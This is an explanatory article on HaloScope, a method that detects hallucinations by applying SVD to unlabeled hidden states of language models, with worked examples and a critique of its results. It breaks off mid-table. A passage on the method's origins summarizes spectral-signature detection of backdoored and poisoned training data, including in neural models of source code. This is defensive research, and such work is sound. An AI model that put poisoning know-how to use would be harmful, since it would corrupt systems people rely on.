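# Recovering a Hallucination Subspace from Unlabeled Language Model Generations

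## What does it mean to look for hallucinations without labels?

Large language models sometimes give fluent answers that are false or unsupported, which researchers call hallucinations. Hallucination detection flags these answers automatically, usually with a score that rises with the risk. One family of detectors uses the vectors of numbers that the model computes internally instead of its text, and most of these detectors learn from answers that somebody has already labeled true or false. *HaloScope* (Du, Xiao and Li, 2024) proposes collecting a model's unlabeled answers, looking for a geometric pattern in their internal vectors, and using that pattern to label the answers.

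In a talk on the method, Du and colleagues give the example of a model that answers "1985" when asked when Python was invented, although the language came out in 1991. Usually, a person would label that answer false before training starts. In the unlabeled setting, the training data includes only the question and answer, along with thousands of other pairs like it.

Each response gets a single label, even if it is long and contains only one invented date. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for comparing detectors, counts a response as truthful if it agrees in meaning with a true answer and as a hallucination otherwise.

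### From an answer to one vector

A model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists pass through a stack of layers, each of which rewrites every list and mixes in information from earlier tokens. A token's list after a given layer is called a hidden state.

A language model produces a hidden state for every token at every layer. *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) uses OPT-6.7b and Llama-2-7b, which both have 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state. A question and answer totaling 20 tokens therefore produces 640 hidden states, or about 2.6 million numbers. A detector takes only one vector per answer, called the embedding, so someone has to choose which token position and layer to take it from.

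The usual position is the last token. A token's hidden state depends only on the text up to and including that token, so only the last one can carry information from the entire answer. Du and colleagues put the question before the answer and take the last token's state. Li and colleagues average the states of all the answer's tokens. *Language Models Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2025) uses the tokens that spell out the exact answer (the "1985" in the Python example).

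Choosing the layer is harder. Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, reran the 2023 experiments and found that, on simple template sentences, a classifier using Llama-2-7b's hidden states was right 83% of the time at layer 16 and 73% at the last layer. On sentences that OPT-6.7b had generated, the last layer did better, with 64% accuracy against 56% for the middle layer. There is no safe default, and picking the best layer normally takes some labels, which is awkward for a method meant to need none.

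### Supervised probes and what their labels cost

A supervised probe is a small classifier trained on embeddings with correctness labels. The simplest is linear. Mrykhin and Malykh (2026), in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, write it as

p(hallucinated) = σ(wᵀu),

where u is the embedding, w is a list of learned weights of the same length, and σ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts w until p comes out high for hallucinated answers and low for truthful ones. Geometrically, w is a direction, and the probe measures how far along it an answer lies.

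Azaria and Mitchell used a slightly bigger classifier, a neural network with three hidden layers. They assembled 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics. For five topics, they filled in templates from tables and made the false sentences by taking a value from another row, such as giving hydrogen an atomic number of 34. For the sixth, ChatGPT wrote scientific facts and their opposites, and two annotators checked them. When trained on five topics and tested on the one left out, the classifier averaged 71% to 83% accuracy, depending on the language model, compared with 50% for guessing.

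Accuracy depends on the cut-off for flagging an answer, so most papers instead report AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a random hallucinated answer a higher risk score than a random truthful one. Suppose two hallucinated answers score 0.9 and 0.4, and three truthful ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. Of the six possible pairs, the hallucinated answer scores higher in five, because 0.9 is higher than all three truthful scores and 0.4 is higher than two. The AUROC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83. Ties count as half. Chance is 0.5, and a value well below 0.5 means the scores separate the two groups but rank them in reverse.

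In the 2023 experiment, labels were easy to get from tables, but the model had not written the sentences. Servedio and colleagues found that probes still have trouble generalizing to text that a model generates itself. Labeling a model's own answers requires a reference answer or a person. Mrykhin and Malykh could label 10,000 training answers by checking for a matching string because their trivia benchmark already had reference answers. Outside a benchmark, nobody has the reference answer, and anyone who did would hardly need the detector.

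Changing the model changes both the answers and the hidden states. The data set in *Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals* (2026) illustrates the work involved in labeling answers. The model under study answers each question twice, once with reference evidence and once without. A second model compares both answers with the evidence and marks the false passages, and human annotations serve as a check on those marks. The resulting labels apply only to that one model's answers.

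The argument that labels become useless when the model is replaced is a bit overstated, though. One can feed one model's answer to another as plain text and use the second model's hidden states to detect hallucinations. When Mrykhin and Malykh tried this on trivia questions, each detector generally did best on its own model's answers, but the detector built on the largest model was typically the best for any model's answers. Changing the subject hurt detection far more. When they trained linear probes on two of three data sets (trivia, school mathematics, medical exams) and tested on the third, the AUROC fell to between 0.51 and 0.57. New kinds of question therefore seem at least as strong a reason to keep collecting labels as new models are.

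### How benchmarks decide what is correct

Even a method that trains without labels needs them for testing, and there are two common ways to produce them at scale.

Text similarity is one way to judge whether an answer is truthful. Du and colleagues call an answer truthful if its similarity to the reference exceeds 0.5 on BLEURT, a learned measure, and they repeat some tests with ROUGE-L, which counts the words that two texts share in the same order. For example, suppose the reference is "William Shakespeare" and the answer is "It was written by Shakespeare". They share one word, which is a fifth of the answer and half of the reference. ROUGE-L combines the two fractions into a score of 0.29, so the correct answer is labeled a hallucination.

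The other way is to have a second language model judge the answer. In *OpenHalDet* the judge, GPT-4o-mini, receives the question, the acceptable answers and any known wrong ones, and returns "correct", "hallucination" or "abstention". It can label the Shakespeare answer correct, but the quality of the labels still depends on the reference list and the judge.

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compared the judge and ROUGE-L with human verdicts on 200 answers from a Mistral model. People agreed with 74% of the judge's error flags and 40% of ROUGE-L's, using a cut-off of 0.3 for ROUGE-L. Each caught 96% of the real errors. The sample deliberately included many cases where the two disagreed, so these figures don't indicate ordinary error rates. *HALP* (2026) used a more ordinary sample, also of 200, and found that a GPT-4 judge matched the human consensus 97% of the time, but it tested models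 that answer questions about images.

A detector's measured performance can depend heavily on the choice of label. Perplexity, a measure of how improbable a model's words were under its own predictions, had an AUROC of 0.852 on one set of Mistral answers with ROUGE-L labels and 0.584 with judge labels. Answer length is part of the problem. In *The Illusion of Progress*, answers of more than 100 tokens consistently scored below the ROUGE-L cut-off whether or not they were true, so a detector that responded only to length would appear to detect false answers.

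Researchers also disagree on how to classify "I don't know". *The Illusion of Progress* counts a refusal as a hallucination, Li and colleagues exclude it, and *CHORD* (2026) groups it with correct answers. AUROCs from these sources are therefore not directly comparable.

### The unlabeled mixture

Now take the training labels away. Du and colleagues describe what remains as a mixture of two distributions:

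P_unlabeled = (1 − π) P_true + π P_hal

Here P_true is the distribution of truthful question-and-answer pairs, P_hal is the distribution of hallucinated ones, and π is the hallucination rate. If a model gets 300 of 1,000 questions wrong, π is 0.3. Each answer came from one of the two distributions, but there are no labels to show which one.

One might hope that a big enough pile of answers would make up for this. It doesn't, and Bayes' rule shows why. The probability that an answer with embedding x is hallucinated is

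π · p_hal(x) / p_unlabeled(x),

where the small p stands for a density. Unlabeled data can pin down the denominator as precisely as one likes. It gives no separate access to the numerator. Suppose the embeddings form two clumps of equal size. Perhaps everything on the left is true and everything on the right false, or the other way round, or perhaps each clump is half and half. All three stories have π = 0.5 and produce exactly the same cloud of points, and a million more answers would not tell them apart.

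So some assumption has to come from outside the data. HaloScope's assumption is roughly that hallucinated answers lie unusually far from the average along the few directions in which embeddings vary most.

### Finding the directions of greatest variation

Singular value decomposition (SVD) is the standard tool for finding those directions. For example, six answers might have embeddings of two numbers each, instead of 4,096, with an average of (3, 3). The first step, centering, subtracts that average from every embedding.

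| Answer | Embedding | Centered | Position along v₁ | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 2) | (−2, −1) | −2.12 | 4.5 |
| B | (2, 1) | (−1, −2) | −2.12 | 4.5 |
| C | (1, 1) | (−2, −2) | −2.83 | 8 |
| D | (2, 2) | (−1, −1) | −1.41 | 2 |
| E | (5, 7) | (2, 4) | 4.24 | 18 |
| F | (7, 5) | (4, 2) | 4.24 | 18 |

When plotted, A to D cluster at the lower left, and E and F are far away at the upper right. The points spread out most along the diagonal, v₁ = (0.71, 0.71). Their squared positions add up to 55 along this direction and only 5 along the perpendicular one.

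In general one stacks the N centered embeddings as the rows of a matrix F and factors it as F = UΣVᵀ. The columns of V are the right singular vectors, and the first of them, the leading direction, solves

v₁ = argmax over unit vectors v of Σᵢ ⟨fᵢ, v⟩²,

where ⟨fᵢ, v⟩ is the position of answer i along v. The maximum equals σ₁², the square of the first singular value, so σ₁ is √55 in the example. The second singular vector does the same job among all directions perpendicular to the first, and so on down. By Pythagoras, the line with the largest squared positions along it is also the line with the smallest squared distances to it, which is why people describe v₁ as the best-fitting line through the centered points. Readers who know principal component analysis have met all this before: on centered data, the first principal component is v₁, and the variance along it is σ₁²/N.

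If E and F are the hallucinated answers, the last column of the table separates them perfectly from the other answers. Squaring matters because SVD does not fix the sign of v₁, and −v₁ fits just as well.

### Three claims to keep apart

A neat picture like this one runs together three claims that can fail separately.

The weakest claim is that hidden states contain some information about truth. Several groups have built probes that beat chance on topics they were not trained on, which is decent evidence for this claim. It is less clear what the information consists of. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) tested probes on statements and on transformed versions of the same statements, and argues that representations of truthfulness rely on superficial resemblance.

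A stronger claim is that the information lies in only a few directions. The 2023 classifier does not establish this, because a network with three hidden layers can combine signals from across the whole space. A successful linear probe is better evidence because its w is a single direction, but that direction may work only on the data set used to train the probe. Orgad and colleagues found that error detectors generalize within a skill but not across skills, which is evidence against a single universal truth direction. If each skill has its own direction, a batch of answers that mixes skills may need many directions rather than a few.

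Finally, the paper claims that one can find those directions without labels, which does not follow from being able to find them with labels. In the six-point example, suppose the false answers are A and E, the two whose second number is larger than their first. The direction perpendicular to the diagonal then separates false answers from true ones. A supervised probe would find that direction and rank all eight pairs of a false and a true answer correctly. SVD does not use labels, so it returns the same diagonal as before, and the squared positions along it give an AUROC of 5/8.

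## How does HaloScope turn unlabeled answers into a detector?

In HaloScope, Du and colleagues first score every unlabeled answer by how far its embedding lies from the average along the leading singular directions, and use a cut-off to turn the scores into rough labels. They then train an ordinary classifier on those labels. They use the singular vectors only to produce the labels, so new answers go straight to the classifier.

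### Collecting the embeddings

The model answers each question once. For trivia questions, the prompt is an instruction to answer concisely, followed by the question. For reading comprehension, a passage comes before the question. The model generates its answers with beam search, which keeps the five most probable partial answers at each step and outputs the most probable finished one. Drawing one answer at random per question gave similar results.

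The last token's hidden state at a chosen layer then becomes the embedding fᵢ. Each layer computes an update and adds it to the incoming hidden state. Du and colleagues use the state after this addition for Llama-2 models and the update alone for OPT models, because those locations gave better detectors.

For Llama-2-7b on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite popular misconceptions, the embedding matrix F has 512 rows and 4,096 columns. Du and colleagues center F, factor the result as UΣVᵀ, and keep the first k columns of V, trying values of k from 1 to 10. The centered matrix can have up to 511 nonzero singular values, so even the largest subspace they tried may leave out about 500 directions along which the answers vary.

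They call the span of those k columns the hallucination subspace, but its connection to hallucination is still a hypothesis. The computation so far has used no information about whether the answers are true, and it would also return k columns if every answer were correct.

### Scoring each answer

With one direction, an answer's membership score is its squared position along that direction:

ζᵢ = ⟨fᵢ, v₁⟩².

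With k directions it becomes

ζᵢ = (1/k) Σⱼ σⱼ ⟨fᵢ, vⱼ⟩²,

where j runs from 1 to k and σⱼ is the j-th singular value. A high score counts as evidence of hallucination.

Squaring removes the sign of the projection, so answers seven units from the average on opposite sides get the same score. This is partly a convenience, because SVD doesn't determine the sign, and a signed score would need someone to identify which side holds the false answers. Squaring also lets the score catch false answers that scatter in both directions. The drawback is that a truthful answer far from the average on either side scores as high as a false answer at the same distance.

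The weights σⱼ favor the directions with the largest singular values. Over the whole data set, the squared positions along vⱼ add up to σⱼ². The score multiplies each squared position by σⱼ, so direction j contributes σⱼ³ to the total before the division by k, which is the same for every answer and doesn't affect the ranking. A direction with twice the singular value of another therefore contributes eight times as much, and even with k = 10 the first one or two directions may largely decide the ranking.

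Mahalanobis distance, a standard measure for spotting outliers, treats the directions in the opposite way. It divides each squared position by the variance along that direction, which is σⱼ²/N:

Mᵢ = Σⱼ ⟨fᵢ, vⱼ⟩² / (σⱼ²/N).

Every direction now contributes exactly N to the total. An answer gets a high Mahalanobis distance if it is unusual relative to the spread in a direction, even when that spread is tiny, whereas it gets a high membership score if it is far out in absolute terms, mostly in directions where all the answers vary a lot. The membership score is the better choice if truthfulness drives the largest variation. If topic or answer length drives it, the weights amplify that instead. Du and colleagues found that the weighted score worked somewhat better than the same score with every σⱼ set to 1.

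### Why should the distant answers be the false ones?

In their talk, Du and colleagues explain the method geometrically. Once the mean is subtracted, truthful answers lie close to the origin and hallucinated ones lie farther away. The leading direction, v₁, maximizes the sum of squared positions along it, so distant answers have the most influence. One answer eight units out adds as much as 64 answers one unit out. This pulls v₁ toward the hallucinations, which then get the largest scores. In the paper, Du and colleagues are more careful, writing only that hallucinated answers "may exhibit anomalous behavior" and tying the picture to cases where a small to moderate share of the answers is false.

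A little arithmetic shows why the share matters. Let m_true and m_hal be the average embeddings of the truthful and hallucinated answers, and let D be the distance between them. The overall average is

μ = (1 − π) m_true + π m_hal,

so it sits on the line between the two group averages, closer to the bigger group. Its distance from the truthful average is πD, and its distance from the hallucinated average is (1 − π)D. With π = 0.25, the hallucinated group is centered three times as far out as the truthful one, which becomes nine times after squaring. At π = 0.5 the two distances are equal. Beyond that the truthful answers are the distant minority, and a high score points to the wrong group.

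False answers might also lie far from the average because there are many ways to get a question wrong, so they scatter more widely than truthful answers even if both groups have nearly the same average. In that case the hallucination rate matters less and the squaring matters more. The argument works in either case, but it only shows what might happen. Answers could also end up far from the average for reasons unrelated to truth.

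### A worked example

Suppose a model has answered eight questions, and each answer's embedding has two numbers. Answers 7 and 8 are false, but the method isn't given this information. The average embedding is (6, 6).

| Answer | In fact | Embedding | Centered | Position along v₁ | Score ζ | Pseudo-label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | (4, 6) | (−2, 0) | −1.6 | 2.56 | truthful |
| 2 | true | (6, 4) | (0, −2) | −1.2 | 1.44 | truthful |
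| 3 | true | (7, 3) | (1, −3) | −1.0 | 1.00 | truthful |
| 4 | true | (3, 6) | (−3, 0) | −2.4 | 5.76 | truthful |
| 5 | true | (3, 7) | (−3, 1) | −1.8 | 3.24 | truthful |
| 6 | true | (1, 1) | (−5, −5) | −7.0 | 49.00 | hallucinated |
| 7 | false | (11, 11) | (5, 5) | 7.0 | 49.00 | hallucinated |
| 8 | false | (13, 10) | (7, 4) | 8.0 | 64.00 | hallucinated |

To find v₁ by hand, add up three things over the centered embeddings: the squares of the first numbers (122), the squares of the second numbers (80), and the products of the two (72). These are the entries of the matrix FᵀF:

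FᵀF = [122, 72; 72, 80].

The right singular vectors are the directions that this matrix stretches without turning, and the stretching factors are the squared singular values. Multiplying the matrix by (0.8, 0.6) gives a first entry of 122 × 0.8 + 72 × 0.6 = 140.8, which is 176 × 0.8, and a second entry of 72 × 0.8 + 80 × 0.6 = 105.6, which is 176 × 0.6. So (0.8, 0.6) is a singular vector with σ² = 176. The two factors add up to the sum of the diagonal entries, 122 + 80 = 202, so the other factor is 26. Since 176 is the larger factor, v₁ is (0.8, 0.6), and v₂ is the perpendicular direction, (−0.6, 0.8).

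An answer's position along v₁ is 0.8 times its first centered number plus 0.6 times its second. For answer 8 that is 0.8 × 7 + 0.6 × 4 = 8, and the score is 64.

The last step is the threshold T. Answers that score above T get the pseudo-label "hallucinated" and the rest get "truthful". Any T from 5.76 up to just below 49 gives the labels in the table, and seven of the eight are right. (In practice, Du and colleagues choose T, k and the layer on a separate validation set of 100 questions, which is where labels come back in.)

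The mistake is answer 6, which is true but lies as far out on the negative side as answer 7 does on the positive side. Squaring gives them the same value, so no threshold can separate them. The signed positions would have separated true from false perfectly, since only the false answers have positive positions, but using them requires knowing that positive means false. Answer 6 also influenced the choice of direction, because it contributes 49 of the 176 units of squared position along v₁, compared with 113 from the two false answers and 14 from the other five true answers.

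The group averages follow the earlier rule, with π equal to 0.25. The average position of the two false answers is 7.5 units from the center, and that of the six true answers is 2.5 units from it on the other side.

Adding the second direction changes little. The singular values are about 13.3 and 5.1, and the two-direction scores are 427 for answer 8, 328 for answers 6 and 7, and at most 46 for the others. Mahalanobis distance gives a different order. Answer 3 is only one unit out along v₁ but three units out along v₂, where the answers vary much less. Its Mahalanobis value is 2.8, higher than the 2.5 for answer 7, so a true answer ranks above a false one. HaloScope's weighting ranks the answers better here because the example puts the false answers along the direction of greatest variation, and it would be easy to build an example where it ranks them worse.

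### Training the classifier

The classifier, g, takes an embedding and returns one number, positive for truthful and negative for hallucinated. It is a small neural network with one hidden layer of 1,024 units. For an embedding of 4,096 numbers, it has about 4.2 million weights.

Ideally, training would minimize the quantity

(share of unflagged answers with g ≤ 0) + (share of flagged answers with g > 0),

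where a flagged answer is one with the pseudo-label "hallucinated". Each term is a share of its own group, so the two groups count equally whatever their sizes. This makes mistakes in the smaller group expensive. In the worked example, answer 6 is one of only three flagged answers and so accounts for a third of the second term.

An error count can't guide gradual training, because moving g from −0.3 to −0.2 leaves it unchanged. Du and colleagues therefore use the sigmoid loss, a smooth version of the count. The loss for an unflagged answer is 1/(1 + eᵍ), which is 0.12 when g = 2 and 0.88 when g = −2. For a flagged answer, it is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵍ). The loss for one answer never exceeds 1, which limits the effect of a single wrong pseudo-label. The more common logistic loss grows without limit as g moves further in the direction that contradicts the pseudo-label.

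Training runs for 50 passes over the data in batches of 512. The TruthfulQA set has 512 unlabeled answers, so each pass is a single update, and 50 updates is very little training for a network with millions of weights.

To check a new answer, one computes its embedding at the same layer and applies the classifier. The truthfulness score is

S = eᵍ / (1 + eᵍ),

which lies between 0 and 1, and answers below a chosen cut-off count as hallucinations. One could also skip the classifier and project the new embedding onto the hallucination subspace, but that did worse in Du and colleagues' tests with Llama-2.

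HaloScope takes little computation to check an answer because it needs only the one answer the model generates for the user. Several rival detectors have the model answer the same question repeatedly and measure how much the answers disagree. Du and colleagues used ten samples per question for those methods, and the computation grows in proportion to the number of samples.

The choice of classifier matters because the pseudo-labels mark both ends of the leading direction as hallucinated and the middle as truthful. A network with a hidden layer can learn this two-sided rule, but a linear classifier can't, because it flags everything on one side of a boundary and nothing on the other. In the worked example, the best a linear classifier could do is flag answers 7 and 8 and clear answer 6, which happens to correct the mistake. If there were false answers at both ends, it would have to miss some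 of them.

The version of HaloScope in Li and colleagues' benchmark uses logistic regression, which is linear. It searches up to 15 principal components and orients the score so that larger values mean higher risk. It also tries different thresholds, trains a temporary classifier for each, and keeps the threshold whose classifier has the best AUROC against the training labels. Because it uses these labels, this version is not strictly unsupervised, and its results don't exactly represent the original algorithm's performance.

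### Where the method comes from

Before HaloScope, researchers were using principal components of hidden states to look for truthfulness. In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) put each question and answer in a prompt about how truthful the answer was and took the last token's hidden state. They paired these states, subtracted one from the other in each pair, and normalized the differences. Their "reading vector" is the first principal component of those differences. Typically 5 to 128 pairs were enough, and random pairing often worked.

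The score for a new text is the signed dot product of its hidden state with the reading vector. Labels are used at the end to decide which sign means "true" and which layer to use. One setup used 25 labeled examples for this.

Du and colleagues say they depart from this work by using a subspace instead of one direction, training a classifier on top, and testing more broadly. They don't list squaring the score, which is arguably a bigger change than any of these. A signed score needs a few labels to determine which end corresponds to false answers, but it works whether or not false answers are rare. Squaring removes the need for those labels but relies on false answers lying farther from the center than true ones.

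The squared score comes from robust statistics, the study of estimates that stay accurate when some of the data are corrupt. The mixture of truthful and hallucinated answers follows a standard model in that field, Huber's contamination model from 1964. *Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) used the score to clean training data. The method trains a model and computes a gradient for each example, which describes how the error on that example changes with the model's parameters. It centers the gradients, finds their top right singular vector, and scores each example by its gradient's squared projection onto that vector, as in the one-direction formula above. It then removes some of the highest-scoring examples and repeats the process. On a spam data set with 1% corrupted examples, this reduced the test error to about 7%, compared with 13% or more for other defenses and 3% on clean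 data.

The same year, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, applied the score to a network's internal representations. They corrupted images by adding a small mark and a wrong label to each, using as few as 250 corrupted images alongside 5,000 clean ones. The score failed on raw pixels but worked on the network's later layers. They suggest that training amplifies the mark because the mark alone is enough to predict the label. Their analysis also assumes that less than half of the data is corrupted.

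HaloScope uses the same geometry as work on detecting poisoned images, but the explanation for why it works there doesn't obviously apply to language models. Training an image classifier on poisoned data directly encourages it to separate the poisoned images from the rest. A language model is trained to predict text, which doesn't so clearly encourage it to separate false answers from true ones.

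*Backdoors in Neural Models of Source Code* (2020) had already used several directions. It found that the top singular vector was not always enough to expose poisoned programs, so it switched to the length of the projection onto the top ten. HaloScope also weights each direction by its singular value.

HaloScope most closely resembles its authors' earlier method, SAL ("separate and learn"). Du, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, designed SAL to recognize inputs of a kind missing from a classifier's training data, such as photographs of an unfamiliar category. Diakonikolas is a coauthor, which links SAL directly to the robust-statistics work. SAL starts from a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar inputs, scores each by the squared projection of its gradient onto the top singular vector, applies a threshold, and trains a second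 classifier with the sigmoid loss. The HaloScope paper cites this work and describes its own approach and problem formulation as different. The two methods still have a lot in common, and Du's doctoral dissertation, *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025), includes both.

Some of HaloScope's changes to SAL are for convenience. It uses hidden states instead of gradients, so it doesn't have to compute a gradient for every answer. It also uses several weighted directions, although extra directions had made little difference in SAL.

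The most consequential change from SAL is that HaloScope has no clean data, meaning no set of answers known to be true. SAL has a labeled set of familiar inputs and uses them at every stage. It trains the classifier that supplies the gradients on them, centers on their average gradient, sets the threshold so that about 95% of them fall below it, and uses them as the "normal" examples when training the final classifier. HaloScope instead centers on the average of the whole mixture, takes its threshold from the validation questions, and trains on unflagged answers that may include hallucinations it missed.

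The center matters most for the geometric argument. In SAL, the center stays with the familiar inputs, so the outliers are still the distant group even when they make up 60% of the unlabeled examples. In HaloScope, the center moves toward the false answers as they become more common. When 60% of the answers are false, the average truthful answer is 1.5 times as far from the center as the average false one.

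## What did the original experiments show, and how many labels did they use?

Du and colleagues ran their 2024 experiments on four open models: Llama-2-chat in sizes of 7 and 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and OPT in sizes of 6.7 and 13 billion. All four are small and old by 2026 standards, so the results are better evidence about the method than about current models.

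The questions came from four benchmarks. TruthfulQA has the popular misconceptions, and TriviaQA asks for facts without any supporting text. CoQA and TyDiQA-GP come with a passage to read, and CoQA's questions form a conversation about it. From each benchmark, Du and colleagues took 25% of the questions for testing and 100 for validation, and used the answers to the rest as the unlabeled set. For TruthfulQA, that works out to 205 test questions, 100 validation questions and 512 unlabeled answers. (In their talk, Du and colleagues give the split as 75% for training, 100 for validation and the remainder for testing, which would leave only about 104 test questions. The paper's count of 512 unlabeled answers fits the paper's version.)

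Correctness was judged by the BLEURT rule, with a cut-off of 0.5. Every question had a reference answer, so labels were available for each entire benchmark. The 512 "unlabeled" answers also had labels, but the training procedure ignored those labels.

### The main results

Du and colleagues compared HaloScope with nine published detectors and with their own modified version of one of them. They report AUROC as a percentage, so chance is 50 and one point equals 0.01 on the usual 0-to-1 scale.

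| Benchmark | Unlabeled answers | Test answers | HaloScope, Llama-2-7b | Best rival, Llama-2-7b | HaloScope, OPT-6.7b | Best rival, OPT-6.7b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 512 | 205 | 78.64 | 67.95 | 73.17 | 63.91 |
| TriviaQA | 7,370 | 2,490 | 77.40 | 75.96 | 72.36 | 71.49 |
| CoQA | 5,887 | 1,996 | 76.42 | 74.70 | 77.64 | 71.23 |
| TyDiQA-GP | 2,672 | 924 | 94.04 | 80.38 | 80.98 | 75.28 |

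HaloScope came first in all eight comparisons, but its lead ranged from less than 1 point (OPT on TriviaQA) to almost 14 (Llama on TyDiQA-GP). On TruthfulQA, it beat a modified version of contrast-consistent search (CCS) by 10.69 points. CCS looks for a direction that gives consistent probabilities to a statement and its negation. For Llama on TriviaQA and CoQA, the runner-up was lexical similarity, which measures only how much the wording of ten sampled answers overlaps. HaloScope needs no extra answers, so it would be more practical even if the two performed equally well.

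The comparison wasn't quite even, because Du and colleagues tuned HaloScope on labeled validation questions but ran the competing methods with the default settings from those methods' original papers. Four of the competing methods scored below 50 on TyDiQA-GP with Llama-2-7b, the lowest being lexical similarity at 44.41. Someone with labels could have reversed that score to get 55.59. That is still far below HaloScope's 94.04, but it shows that a single decision made with labels can add 11 points.

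The experiments on larger models used only two benchmarks and two rival methods. With Llama-2-13b, HaloScope scored 80.37 on TruthfulQA and 95.68 on TyDiQA-GP; with OPT-13b, it scored 82.41 and 81.58. On two tasks other than question answering, HaloScope outperformed all three rival methods tested, scoring 79.37 on sentences from machine-written articles and 75.84 on summaries.

Changing the rule for judging whether answers were correct affected competing methods more than it did HaloScope. When ROUGE-L replaced BLEURT for labeling, HaloScope's AUROC on TruthfulQA fell from 78.64 to 74.16. Perplexity's AUROC fell from 56.77 to 42.62, while lexical similarity's rose from 55.69 to 67.78, perhaps partly because that method also uses ROUGE-L to compare the sampled answers. HaloScope still scored highest, but its lead over the next-best method shrank from 10.69 points to 6.38.

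### How precise are these numbers?

Most of the paper's further experiments rely on the TruthfulQA benchmark, whose test set has only 205 answers. Another 205 questions of the same kind would have given a somewhat different AUROC, and the standard error measures how much the AUROC would typically vary between such sets.

AUROC is a share of pairs, which makes the data look more plentiful than they are. If 102 of the answers are hallucinated and 103 are truthful, there are 10,506 pairs, and 10,506 independent pairs would give a standard error of just 0.4 points. But each answer appears in about a hundred pairs, so one odd answer shifts all of them together. A standard approximation allows for this:

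SE² = [A(1 − A) + (m − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (mn).

A is the AUROC as a fraction, and m and n are the numbers of hallucinated and truthful answers. Q₁ = A/(2 − A) estimates the chance that two random hallucinated answers both outscore the same truthful one, and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A) estimates the chance that one hallucinated answer outscores two truthful ones. With A = 0.7864, the standard error is 0.032, or 3.2 points, which gives a 95% interval of about 72 to 85. If one kind of answer were three times as common as the other, the standard error would be 3.3 or 4.1 points, depending on which was rarer.

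Du and colleagues repeated the TruthfulQA test with a different random split, and HaloScope's AUROC fell from 78.64 to 76.39. The average change across all eleven detectors was 2.75 points, and semantic entropy, which measures how much sampled answers differ in meaning, changed by 5.55. A standard error of 3 points would produce changes of roughly this size, so the repeat is some evidence that the estimate is about right.

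The HaloScope paper cites the second split as showing "the statistical significance" of the method. Two splits can't establish that in general, but HaloScope's lead on TruthfulQA, 10.69 points in one split and 11.16 in the other, is large compared with the noise. Its narrower leads are less certain. The TriviaQA and CoQA test sets are bigger, with a standard error of about 1 point for each detector. For Llama-2-7b, HaloScope leads there by 1.44 and 1.72 points, only slightly more than the standard error of the difference if the two detectors' errors are independent.

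More recent work sometimes reports this uncertainty directly. *PARALLAX* (2026) checks every AUROC above 85 by resampling the test set 1,000 times with replacement and reporting the range of the middle 95% of results. An AUROC doesn't count as reliably high if the bottom of that range is below 80. *PARALLAX* also shuffles the test labels 30 times to confirm that the AUROC then falls to about 50. HaloScope's 94.04 on TyDiQA-GP would very likely pass the first check, because its standard error with 924 test answers is only about 0.8 points. Neither check retrains the detector, so neither measures how much results vary between training runs.

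### How close does HaloScope come to a supervised probe?

To measure how the lack of labels affected performance, Du and colleagues trained a classifier on the same answers with labels. On TruthfulQA with Llama-2-7b, this classifier scored 81.04 and HaloScope scored 78.64. They describe HaloScope's score as a favorable match to the supervised score, which they treat as an upper bound.

The gap of 2.4 points is smaller than the standard error of either number. Both detectors faced the same test questions, so their errors partly cancel when one subtracts them. How much they cancel depends on the correlation between the errors, r:

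SE_gap = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r · SE₁ · SE₂).

With r = 0.5, the standard error of the gap is about 3.1 points, and the 95% interval runs from −3.7 to 8.5. With r = 0.8, the interval runs from −1.5 to 6.3. So the result is compatible with HaloScope losing anywhere from nothing to 6 points by going without training labels.

The supervised classifier's score of 81.04 is the ceiling only for that kind of classifier trained on 512 labeled examples. That is not many for a vector of 4,096 numbers, and more labels might well have raised the score.

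There is also reason to think that 78.64 is a slightly lucky number. Du and colleagues reran the TruthfulQA experiment with fewer unlabeled answers:

| Unlabeled answers | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 73.34 | 76.09 | 75.61 | 73.00 | 75.50 | 78.64 |

They conclude that performance drops slightly with less data, but the drop depends almost entirely on the last column. The first five results are within about 3 points of each other and show no clear trend, with 400 answers giving a worse result than 100. The last column uses only 12 more answers than the fifth, an increase of 2.4%, which apparently added 3.14 points.

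Twelve answers are very unlikely to explain the jump. It is about one standard error of the test set, although most of that error would cancel if both runs used the same test questions. Noise in training is the more likely cause. Each run may draw different answers, start the classifier from different random weights, or end up with a different layer or threshold after tuning. HaloScope's score seems able to change by 2 or 3 points by chance when it is retrained.

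Other variations on the same experiment also scored a little lower. The second split gave 76.39, and sampling the unlabeled answers at random instead of using beam search gave 76.62. For Llama-2-7b on TruthfulQA, 76 or 77 is probably a better single figure than 78.64. HaloScope would then be 4 or 5 points behind the supervised classifier, assuming the classifier's 81.04 was not also high by chance.

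If the number of unlabeled answers barely matters between 100 and 500, as the table suggests, then the leading directions are already fairly stable with 100 answers, and collecting thousands more may not be worth the effort. That would make the method easy to set up, but it would weaken the argument for collecting large amounts of user traffic.

### Which design choices matter?

Du and colleagues varied the main parts of their method one at a time. The choice of layer matters most. With Llama-2-7b on TruthfulQA, the AUROC rises through the early layers, peaks around layers 8 to 14 of 32, and then declines. They suggest that the early layers are still gathering context and that the last ones become overconfident as they produce the next-word prediction. This is a reasonable guess, but the experiment doesn't test it.

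A separate comparison measures how much the choice of layer matters. It adds up the membership scores from all layers, as someone might do without knowing which one to use.

| Score | Llama-2-7b, TruthfulQA | Llama-2-7b, TyDiQA-GP | OPT-6.7b, TruthfulQA | OPT-6.7b, TyDiQA-GP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
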